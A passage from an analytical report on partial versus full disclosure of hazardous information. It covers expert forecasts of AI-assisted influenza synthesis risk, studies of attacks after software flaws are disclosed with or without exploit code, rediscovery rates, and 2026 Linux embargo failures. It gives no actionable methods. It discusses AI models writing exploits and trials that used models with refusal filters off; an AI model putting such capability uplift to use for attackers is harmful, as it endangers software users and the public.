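| AI matches the top team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is to keep the leading models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their refusals. The second is to legally require companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Because the 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguards, it does not show how much of the reduction the experts attributed to restricting models.

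In the table, the experts raised their estimate slightly more for a good test score than for half of all non-experts being able to make the virus, though the second sounds far more alarming. They may have taken the score as a sign of broader ability, or the difference may be noise. Either way, reading both answers as "several times higher" is safer than relying on the exact figures.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that test score until after 2030, but o3 had matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the annual risk had risen to 1.5% by then. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts, their median estimate was 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the second survey had a different mix of people and a slightly broader definition of the disaster. Still, it suggests that when a condition comes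 true, people change their estimates less than they had said they would.

In the second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the Active Site result before it was published. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the real figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

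Surveys like these help show which evidence would change informed people's minds, and by how much, but they cannot measure how often a very rare event happens. If the true annual chance is 0.3%, the probability of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97%. If it is 1.5%, the probability is still 86%, so observing ten such years would barely help distinguish the two. The median also does not show how widely respondents disagreed. In the second survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more.

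The estimate for the two safeguards has the same weakness, because it is based on what experts believe the safeguards would do, not on tests of them. It also assumes that leading models stay closed, though capable open-weight models are already available.

### The missing comparison

Trials of this kind compare AI help with a status quo, usually people using the internet without AI. The abstract of a RAND-led paper, reproduced by Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs such studies, defines them this way. Few trials, if any, compare people given a partial release with people given the full one.

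Combining the existing trials does not fill that gap. Active Site's participants used models with the filters off, so its trial compared unrestricted AI with no AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the barrier to expert knowledge as narrowing "despite existing model safeguards", but they compared those models with the internet. The tasks were too different to subtract one result from the other.

A direct test would need three groups of people working on a harmless task, matching the three AI model runs described earlier. Active Site left everyone to find their own methods. If it had given a third group full written instructions, the trial would have shown how much not having the method held the others back.

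Such a trial would have to be large. If 6% of people succeeded with the partial version and 12% with the full one, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Experts consulted by FAS (2026) say that noisy biological data and tacit knowledge also make any such effect hard to quantify. Researchers could use fewer people if they counted the steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, but a person can complete most of the steps without producing anything.

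## Attack records after software flaws are disclosed in full or in part

Software comes closer than biology to providing the missing comparison between full and partial disclosure. Some people who find a flaw publish it with working attack code, while others withhold the code or tell only the software's maker. Sensors around the world record the attacks that follow. These records are harder to interpret than a trial because nobody decides at random how each flaw is disclosed, but they count real attacks and cover thousands of flaws.

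### Three dates and what the sensors miss

Researchers try to establish when each flaw became public, when the software's maker released a fix and when someone first exploited the flaw, but any of these dates can be wrong.

Researchers usually take the disclosure date from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of numbered software flaws. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) criticises the website of the same name, which tracks how quickly attackers exploit flaws, for relying on these dates. The complaint is fair, though Jericho works on a competing commercial database. One flaw in the mail program Sendmail became public in 1983, but its CVE number dates from 1999. When the recorded disclosure date is late, an attack that followed the real disclosure can look as though it came first.

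The recorded date of a flaw's first attack is the date of the first attack that somebody noticed. Honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, mostly catch attackers who try every machine they can reach. According to the Zero Day Clock, the honeypots it draws on have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws known to have been exploited, and on 2% of those in operating systems. Intrusion detection systems compare network traffic with signatures of known attacks, so they miss any attack that has no signature yet. Investigators who reconstruct break-ins learn only about victims who called them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of exploited flaws, but as Jericho notes, it gives the date the agency added each flaw, not the date the attacks began.

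Publicity can distort these records. Once the details of a flaw are public, defenders can more easily write a signature to detect attacks on it, and they start counting attacks that nobody had noticed.

### Secret, published and fixed flaws

An early study used 14 honeypots to compare attacks on disclosed flaws with attacks on secret ones. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from the public catalogue and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. Because they had stored the raw traffic, they could also look back for attacks on flaws that were still secret at the time.

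The study measured how attacks on each flaw changed when its status changed, using flaws that stayed secret as a control group. Publishing a flaw without a fix added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw, which also reveals that the flaw exists, added about 0.25. These figures suggest that a fix alerts attackers to a secret flaw, but that publishing the flaw without a fix adds about three times as many attacks.

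The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a fix came out with the announcement, and 40 days after when there was no fix. This fits the idea that attackers learn from fixes, but the difference may also arise because the flaws without a fix were in products that attackers cared less about.

These estimates are fragile because the honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws. In one regression, fixing a public flaw was associated with slightly more attacks, but a model that allowed for the passage of time again showed fewer. Secret flaws drew fewer attacks than fixed ones in every version. The honeypots also counted attempted attacks, which do no damage to computers whose owners have installed the fix.

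### Full and limited disclosure at 960 firms

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that were disclosed to everyone at once with flaws that were disclosed first to the software's maker or to security companies. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

Attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms after full disclosure than after partial disclosure. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were being reported, and Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose times when defenders are busy. The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

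In a summary for LSE Business Review, they argue that the attacks ended early because attackers give up when an attack stops working. They infer that full disclosure must also have sped up the defence, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The inference is reasonable, but attackers might also have moved on for other reasons, such as a newer, more profitable flaw.

The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, when fewer systems have been fixed. In the earlier model, where users fix half of the remaining systems every two weeks, about 71% of systems are exposed to an attack in the first week and 12.5% to one in the sixth. Moving the same attacks forward by five weeks would make them nearly six times as likely to succeed, unless disclosure also made users install the fix much faster. The effect on harm therefore depends on how fast users repair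 their systems, and Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that speed from the attackers' behaviour.

### When exploit code is public

Finders can also publish a flaw and withhold only the exploit. Most flaws never get public exploit code. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, searched two public collections and found exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws. About 4.1% of flaws had public code within a year. Where code appeared, the median wait was two days, but a small part came out very late and raised the mean to 91 days.

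The most quoted evidence on the effects of published exploit code comes from two studies by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports the 2020 study, which covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published exploit code before the fix came out, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Security teams also took longer to deal with those flaws, even after a fix was available.

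The much larger 2021 study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It used Kenna's records from nearly 500 organisations and attack data from the security company Fortinet and others. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the flaws. Attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups, so attackers had exploited 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the others.

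Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the fix, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to repair those flaws, compared with 53 for other flaws.

About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code, so attacks were possible without it. Some attackers wrote their own code or bought it, and some attacks don't need any. But if flaws with public code averaged 15 times as much recorded activity as those without, they accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total. Withholding code seems to have affected how widely attackers used a flaw more than whether anyone used it.

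The 47-day and 98-day figures come from studies of different lengths, so they don't show that the head start doubled in one year. The first study covered 15 months and the second several years. A longer record can include attacks that began very late, and a few of those can change the average a lot. The 98-day figure has also been described as two different quantities. Cyentia describes it as how much earlier attacks began, while Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes it as the period in which attackers used the exploit against more systems than defenders could protect. The two studies agree on the direction, but it would be unwise to plan around either number.

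Both figures compare code published before the fix with other cases, so neither measures the effect of withholding code permanently. They mainly support waiting for the fix before publishing code, which coordinated disclosure already requires. The 15-fold difference is the evidence for withholding the code after the fix.

Kenna, which ranks flaws by danger, supplied much of the data and stood to benefit commercially from evidence that published code is a strong warning sign. Kenna's technology chief said that the 2021 findings "should remove any doubt". Cyentia's co-founder had said of the 2020 study that more research was needed to draw firm conclusions, and that caution suits both studies better.

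### Whether the code causes the attacks

A flaw could attract both published exploit code and heavy attacks because it is worth attacking. If a flaw lets a stranger take over a popular server, researchers will want to demonstrate it and criminals will want to use it, even if neither group helps the other.

Severity ratings explain little of the 15-fold difference in attacks. Householder and colleagues found that a higher rating only slightly increased the chance of published code. The Zero Day Clock records attacks within 90 days of publication on 270 of every 10,000 flaws rated critical and 92 of every 10,000 rated high. That roughly threefold difference is unlikely to produce a 15-fold one when ratings and published code are so loosely connected. Two other factors could explain much more: how many people use the software, which a rating doesn't capture, and the type of flaw, since some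 types were much more likely than others to get public code.

Another possible explanation is that published code makes attacks easier to notice without making them more common, as the 2020 study noted. The 2021 study found that detection signatures arrived later for flaws whose code came out before the fix. Better detection is therefore unlikely to explain the 98 days. The finding is weaker evidence against better detection as the explanation for the 15-fold difference, because attacks that use a private exploit may never be noticed.

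The order of events can also mislead. Researchers sometimes publish code because attacks are already under way and defenders need a way to test their systems.

The comparison between code published before and after the fix may be skewed by differences between makers. Finders often publish early because the maker has ignored them, so the flaws with early code may come disproportionately from slow or unresponsive makers. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to do the same for Linux and the business software maker SAP. A few more slow products in one group could easily produce the ten-day difference in repair times. The study therefore does not show that early code slows repair, though it is evidence against the claim that early code speeds it up.

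Even so, publishing code probably increases attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham found earlier and wider attacks using different data and a different comparison, and using someone else's code is less work than writing your own. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the figure of 15 is better treated as an upper estimate.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Withholding finished exploit code might slow attackers, unless many of them can write their own as soon as they hear of a flaw. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* that someone who attacks large numbers of computers will not build a new exploit while the old ones still work on enough victims.

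They tested this with records of attacks on more than a million computers, collected by the security company Symantec. They compared pairs of attacks on the same software to see whether the later one used the same flaw or a new one. Attacks that reused the old flaw outnumbered those using a new one until more than two years had passed, and new flaws took three to four years to replace old ones completely. Earlier research they cite found that criminals' attack kits contained at most ten to twelve exploits each, although the public databases listed about 50,000 flaws.

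Suppose a criminal is deciding whether to exploit a publicly known flaw. The criminal can try an exploit on a million computers. Of these, 5% run the affected software, and 40% of those still lack the fix. That gives 20,000 new victims, worth $10,000 at 50 cents each. If a reliable exploit costs $20,000 to develop, the criminal will keep using old ones. If somebody publishes the code and adapting it costs $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. In this example, withholding the code prevents the attack even though the flaw is public.

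This reasoning applies best to criminals who will take any victim. A spy targeting one particular ministry can justify spending much more, and Allodi and colleagues mention that fraudsters who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards update their methods quickly. Withholding may also shift some of the harm from one product's users to another's, because criminals who don't get a new exploit keep using their old ones on someone else.

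### How an average delay can be negative

Recent headlines suggest that there is no longer any delay to protect between the release of a fix and the first attack. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes an average for this delay. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives it as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the last figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists.

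The average is negative because some attacks come long before the fix. Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 60 and 10 days before the fix, and three others 5, 10 and 20 days after it. The average is −7 days, although most of the attacks came after the fix. Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, is therefore wrong to say that a negative average means most of the flaws were zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available or the flaw is public), though most of them may have been.

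Zero-days also make the average time from fix to exploitation a poor guide to the effect of partial release, because withholding details can't slow attackers who already knew of the flaw. The average can even fall without anyone working faster if zero-days become a larger share of exploited flaws. For example, if attackers exploit zero-days 30 days before the fix on average and other flaws 30 days after, raising the share of zero-days from 50% to 62% moves the average from zero to about −7 days.

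The Zero Day Clock starts counting when a flaw appears in the US government's flaw database. Its average for 2025 was about 21 days, four weeks later than Mandiant's. By 23 July 2026, Geenens reports, the average for that year's flaws had fallen to −8 hours. VulnCheck, a company that supplies most of the Clock's attack dates, got a very different result from largely the same material:

| Source | Counting starts | Flaws included | Result |
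|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | When the fix comes out | Exploited flaws known to Google and Mandiant | Mean of −7 days for 2025 |
| Geenens, from the Zero Day Clock | When the flaw enters the US database | Exploited flaws numbered in the given year | Mean of 21.5 days for 2025 and −8 hours for 2026 |
| VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) | When the flaw enters the public catalogue | Flaws of any age with exploitation newly confirmed in the period | Median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025 |

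The choice of flaws explains why Mandiant's figure is lower than the Clock's better than the different starting points do. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on investigations of targeted attacks, where attackers are more likely to have zero-days, while the Clock includes hundreds of flaws in things like website plugins. The Clock also often has to use the date when a list added a flaw, which can be later than the first attack. In the 2020 Cyentia and Kenna study, over 80% of exploited flaws had a fix by the time they entered the catalogue, so counting from the fix, as Mandiant does, should usually give a longer delay.

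Zero Day Clock's figures differ from VulnCheck's because the two group flaws by different years. If attackers first exploit a 2019 flaw in 2026, VulnCheck counts a seven-year delay in its 2026 figures, while the Clock adds it to 2019. The Clock's newest year therefore can't contain a long delay. When it published a table in May 2026, the longest possible delay for a flaw from that year was about four months, and there were only 44 such flaws. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges that this grouping makes recent figures too low.

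The Clock's early figures are probably too high. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018, but CISA's list began only in November 2021, so some older attacks are dated years after they happened. The fall from 771 days to zero is therefore exaggerated at both ends. Some of the fall is probably real, since VulnCheck's median also fell by a third. The Clock has since added a much fairer comparison, which follows each year's flaws for the same length of time, 90 days.

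The Clock's count of zero-days also looks too high. Jericho found that it listed 320 for 2024, compared with 89 in the commercial database. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) give Google's counts as 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The Clock treats any attack recorded on the day of disclosure as a zero-day, though some of those attackers may have acted on the announcement. For about a fifth of its flaws, it uses the date of public exploit code in place of an attack date, so those entries can't be used to test whether publishing code leads to earlier attacks.

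For judging partial release, the spread of delays between a flaw's publication and its first known attack is more useful than any average. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 23% had been attacked by the day of publication and another 15% within a month. The remaining 61% had no known attack for more than a month. Withholding details for a few weeks could have affected the 15%, plus any same-day attacks that used the announcement. It could have done little about the 61%, because defenders already had more than a month's warning.

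The security company Rapid7 reports faster attacks than VulnCheck. In the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's figure is only about 39% within a month. The periods studied differ by a few months, but the gap is so large that it probably comes mostly from which flaws each company included.

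### When the code is cheap to write

The older results depend on exploit code being expensive. In the invented example, withholding the code worked because the criminal would have spent $20,000 to gain $10,000. If an AI model can write the exploit for $2,000, roughly what Anthropic's researchers paid for each of their Windows exploits in the laboratory, the attack is profitable whether or not anyone publishes the code. Faster repair would still prevent the attack. If only 3% of the affected computers lacked the fix instead of 40%, the attack would bring in $750, less than the cost of adapting even published code.

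Published code would still help an attacker choose a flaw, because it shows that a particular flaw can be exploited. That help may have become more valuable as the number of flaws has grown. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure made the most difference in busy periods, and 2026 has been exceptionally busy.

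Attack records up to mid-2026 do not show the surge that might be expected when exploits are easy to produce. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of the year, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. Mandiant likewise did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Attackers were slow to adopt new exploits because the old ones still worked, and they may have been slow to adopt the new tools for the same reason.

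Later figures suggest the opposite. Greig reports that Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google attributes the rise more to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks than to new zero-days. One of its analysts thought attackers might be using AI to compare software versions and study fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. VulnCheck's records end in June, before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 became available, so they would leave out much of any recent change.

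Defenders patch too slowly to benefit much from a short delay. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, gives a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 87 days, a 98-day delay would let them protect 54% of systems before the attacks began, compared with about 2% for a three-day delay.

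The direction of the older results probably still holds, because free working code saves everyone who uses it at least some effort. But 47 and 98 days are no longer safe estimates of how much time withholding the code will gain, especially against anyone with a capable model. For a better estimate, researchers could repeat the 2021 comparison on flaws published since the summer of 2026, following each flaw for the same number of days and matching flaws by type and by how widely the software is used. If the 15-fold difference has shrunk to twofold or threefold, criminals are writing their own exploits, and finders would do better to put their effort into getting fixes installed than into withholding code.

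## How soon others find a withheld software flaw

Withholding attack code slows down people who have already heard of a flaw. Before publication, the finder and the software's maker keep the whole flaw secret, which protects users only until somebody else finds it, an event security researchers call rediscovery. The more common rediscovery is, the less time a maker can safely take over a fix, because each week of secrecy gives attackers another chance to find a flaw that users don't know they have.

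### Counting duplicate reports

People who plan to exploit a flaw don't report it, so researchers can't count every discovery. Instead, they count how often two people separately report the same flaw to its maker. This method misses secret discoveries, and usually those made after the fix comes out, since there is little reason to report a fixed flaw. It can also overcount, for example when someone hoping for a reward reports one flaw under several names.

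In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) corrected their first count for the Chrome browser, which included duplicates that came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Removing such errors lowered the duplicate rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The corrected data covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, and 12.7% of them had at least one duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

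Records for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, showed more than one discovery for only two of 57 flaws, but those records were incomplete. They left out the second discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

In the same year, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), reported a much lower rate. It used data on just over 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, supplied by an unnamed group that develops exploits privately. Other people had typically found and made public 5.76% of the underlying flaws within a year and 0.87% within 90 days, although about 40% had become public over the whole 14 years. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before someone outside the group disclosed its flaw.

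### Why the two 2017 estimates disagree

The studies counted different kinds of flaws. A group that supplies exploits for spying chooses flaws that are useful for breaking in, and may be unusually skilled at finding them. Anyone can report flaws to a browser maker, and many of the reported flaws are easy to find.

The two studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted cases where two people reported the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart counted private flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that critics of government secrecy worry most about a rival agency finding the flaw and also keeping quiet, rather than about the public finding or reporting it. Neither study would count such a discovery.

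Part of the gap comes from how the rates were calculated. The 5.76% is the median of yearly rates for the group's whole stockpile, including old flaws that had escaped notice for years. Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 exploits from the day the group found each flaw, and a quarter of those flaws had become public within about 18 months. If the risk was constant over that time, about 17% became public in the first year, which is within the range Herr and colleagues found. The higher figure is the better one to use when deciding whether to withhold a newly found flaw.

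The 90-day figure is an even poorer guide. When Ablon and Bogart repeated the calculation for 30-day periods, the median was zero because at least half of those periods contained no rediscovery, but someone else could still find a new flaw within a month.

A later and larger study found rates between the two. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox:

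| Study | Flaws counted | What counts as rediscovery | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Privately held, with exploits | Someone else makes the flaw public | 5.76% in a year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, versions in general use | A second person reports it | 8.63% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, versions in general use | A second person reports it | 9.27% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, high and critical only | A second person reports it | 10.8% |
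| Herr and colleagues | Android, high and critical only | A second person reports it | 21.9% |

Atefi and colleagues also found that rediscovery was most likely in the first few days after the first report. The chance then fell quickly and stayed low for a long time, even among flaws that the maker had not yet fixed. They suggest that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for years.

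A mixture of easy and hard flaws can produce this pattern. Suppose that 20 of 100 flaws are easy, with a 50% chance each month that someone else finds them, and that the other 80 have a 1% chance. About 11% of the flaws are rediscovered in the first month. By the fourth month, most of the remaining flaws are hard, so the monthly rate has fallen to about 2.5%. A study's result therefore depends heavily on how many easy flaws it includes.

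Duplicate reports from honest researchers may also be a poor guide to what attackers find. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, and these differed in severity, among other things, from the flaws that outside researchers reported.

### The 2008 DNS flaw

The best-known attempt to announce a flaw while withholding its details took place in 2008. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could exploit the flaw to send people who typed a correct web address to a fake site. Many companies' products had the flaw, so a fix from one company could have exposed the others' customers. Kaminsky met a small group of specialists at Microsoft's headquarters at the end of March, and the companies prepared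 their fixes in secret for more than three months.

The software makers released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky told the public that the flaw existed, what an attacker could do with it and how urgently they should install the fix. He withheld the details of how the attack worked, asked other researchers not to speculate about them in public, and promised to present them at a conference on 6 August. The makers had chosen a fix that strengthened a general defence, so comparing the old and new software did not immediately show what he had found.

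The details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was largely right. A security company that Kaminsky had briefed then posted an explanation, apparently by accident. It soon took the post down, but others had already copied it. Researchers published working attack code about two days later.

The secret had therefore lasted more than three months among several companies when nothing was disclosed, but less than two weeks once part of it was. Skilled people then knew there was something serious to find, which gave them a reason to look. The leak also mattered because it confirmed a guess that might otherwise have remained one of several.

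The delay probably still helped. Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test their DNS servers. In the first days after the announcement, 86% of the tests found a vulnerable server, and by about 24 July this had fallen to 52%. Many operators had therefore installed the fix by the time attack code was available. People who test their servers are probably more careful than average, so other servers may have improved less. There is also no similar case for comparison in which full details were published on the first day. Withholding the details may also have delayed some experts, who initially doubted that the flaw was new and could not check.

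### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two cases in the spring of 2026 went worse. Both involved flaws in the Linux kernel. People usually install Linux as a distribution, a packaged version such as Ubuntu. The first flaw, Copy Fail, lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The security firm Theori found the flaw with the help of its own AI tool.

UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* dates the private report of the flaw to 23 March and the fix in the kernel's public source code to 1 April. The flaw became public on 29 April, and working attack code was online within a day. Most distributions released since 2017 were still vulnerable then, four weeks after the fix was published. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days.

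In the mailing-list discussion *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), someone on the kernel side said that this flaw had not stood out until its finders published their exploit. The security team had handled hundreds or thousands of reports since. Saying little about the fix may have kept attackers from noticing it, but it probably also gave distributions no reason to hurry.

The second case, Dirty Frag, was two flaws that together had much the same effect. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's networking developers. On 7 May he gave the details and an exploit to a private mailing list for distributions. His timeline, which a forum user quotes in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, includes a five-day embargo and an agreement that he would publish everything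 if a third party published the exploit first.

Someone published an exploit for one of the flaws that same day. InfoQ (2026) reports that the distributions' maintainers then asked Kim to release his account without waiting, so his exploit came out before they had updates ready. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, confirmed a fix for the first flaw the next morning. InfoQ dates the fix for the second to about 10 May. The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours of the disclosure.

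The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to people who independently discovered the same class of flaw, and iTnews makes the same claim in the title of its article, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. But SiCk (2026), who published one of the exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he built his version from the public fix and did not break the embargo from inside. According to his timeline, quoted by James (2026) in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, another researcher had already said publicly that the fix was for a flaw like Copy Fail.

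SiCk's account covers only his own exploit. The Record reported at the time that the third party's identity was unknown, so someone else may still have found the flaw independently. But if SiCk's release ended the embargo, Dirty Frag is an example of rebuilding a flaw from its fix and is not evidence of rediscovery.

Kim sent his patches to the developers about a week before he told the distributions. A fix was already public when the exploit appeared, so the embargo withheld the explanation of a change that anyone could read. The case shows that such an embargo gives little protection, but it is much weaker evidence about embargoes that begin before any fix is public.

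### Searching near a known flaw

Copy Fail also made the surrounding code a more obvious place to search. Theori had said that its scans had found more flaws in the same area, which it was still disclosing privately. On 13 May another group published Fragnesia, which the Linux distribution AlmaLinux (2026) counted as the third flaw of this kind in that part of the kernel. The group had apparently put exploit code online without warning anyone. A security mailing list contributor who signs as Jan (2026) objected, but accepted that embargoes were rapidly becoming less useful.

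A similar pattern appears in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. *X.js* (2026) counted security notices about a type of flaw that developers had already fixed in the same package. These repeats made up at most 10% of each year's notices through 2024, 14% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. In packages for AI agents and tools, the median gap since the previous notice was 11 days.

These are usually different flaws of the same type, so they do not count as rediscovery. The increase could come from people using AI to search where a flaw has just appeared, or from AI-written code that repeats the same mistakes. In the first case, publishing one flaw would mean that others would find nearby flaws sooner. A finder who knows of several related flaws would then do better to have them all fixed before publishing any.

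### Duplicate reports since AI tools spread

In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people complete purchases in an online shop without paying. According to The Decoder, the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder also quotes someone who sorts incoming reports as saying that after one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports arrive within days. Anand worries about how many others found the flaw and did not report it.

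Some flaws drew many duplicate reports even before these tools existed. One in Herr and colleagues' data had 11. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told them that 16.9% of its most serious reports and 28.1% of those one level down were duplicates. Anand's flaw also sounds easy to find. The short time involved in his story is more striking than the number of people, and we can't tell from one story how often this happens.

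A benchmark gives better evidence that different AI tools find the same flaws. AISLE, a company whose AI system has found hundreds of software flaws, tested whether cheaper models could find some of them again. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models the unfixed code for 95 flaws and told them which files to examine. The best model found 65 with four attempts at each flaw. Together, the models found all but ten.

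Repeated attempts found more flaws because the models were inconsistent. On average, one attempt found 68% of what the same model found in four. Using different models helped further, and 12 attempts divided among three cheap models found 70 of the flaws for $66. Someone who runs the same tool a day later may therefore find a flaw that the first person's run missed.

The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language used for much internet infrastructure. A withheld flaw in an ordinary web application is therefore likely to stay secret for less time than one in an encryption library.

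Telling the models where to look made the task much easier, since the chosen files had a median of 911 lines. AISLE also had a commercial interest in showing what such scanners can do. An AI system had already found every flaw in the test, so the results are weak evidence about flaws that take unusual human insight to find. In a smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), the best of three other models rediscovered three of six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

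Rediscovery has probably become faster, given these results, and Anthropic says it has seen this too. But the results do not give a new rate to replace the older ones. Browser makers could calculate one by repeating the 2017 count on reports from 2026, with a separate count for flaws that people found with AI.

### Shorter deadlines or fewer details

Finders have responded by giving makers less time to fix flaws and by withholding technical details after the fix is released. A shorter deadline leaves others less time to find a flaw before it is fixed. Withholding details is meant to protect people who have not yet installed the fix.

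Project Zero and Anthropic are both moving their disclosure deadlines from 90 days towards 30, but only Anthropic still allows extra time after a fix for users to install it.

Anand argues more broadly that he thinks AI has undermined all four assumptions behind the 90-day practice. As The Decoder summarises them, these were that the finder was probably alone, that any other finder would be slow, that the maker had a comfortable head start, and that attackers would need days or weeks to work backwards from the fix. Anand wants makers to fix critical flaws immediately and researchers to press for shorter deadlines.

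The older data give this argument only modest support. Herr and colleagues found that others had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month and 9.5% within three months. If every maker had used all the time allowed, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would have avoided rediscovery for fewer than three in 100 Chrome flaws and about six in 100 Android flaws. Most rediscovery came too early for a 30-day deadline to prevent. The case for the new deadlines therefore depends on rediscovery having become much more common, or on makers fixing flaws well before the deadline.

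A short deadline can also backfire. Waiting another month leaves some chance that an attacker finds the flaw, but publishing it without a fix reveals it to every attacker at once. Deadlines therefore protect users mainly by getting software makers to work faster, and only if makers nearly always meet them. Makers nearly always met Project Zero's 90-day deadline around 2020, but it is uncertain whether they can meet a 30-day deadline while receiving far more reports from AI tools. Given that risk, Project Zero's choice to shorten its deadline in steps is sensible.

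Withholding details for longer makes sense if attackers can't easily recover them and users install the fix in the meantime. Kaminsky's fix revealed little about the flaw, and he told everyone that it was urgent. The public fix for Copy Fail came with no comparable warning, and most distributions were still exposed four weeks later. A finder who withholds the details should therefore say how serious the flaw is, even though this will prompt some people to look for it. With current AI tools they might need much less than 13 days, so the warning will help most where updates install automatically or operators can act within hours.

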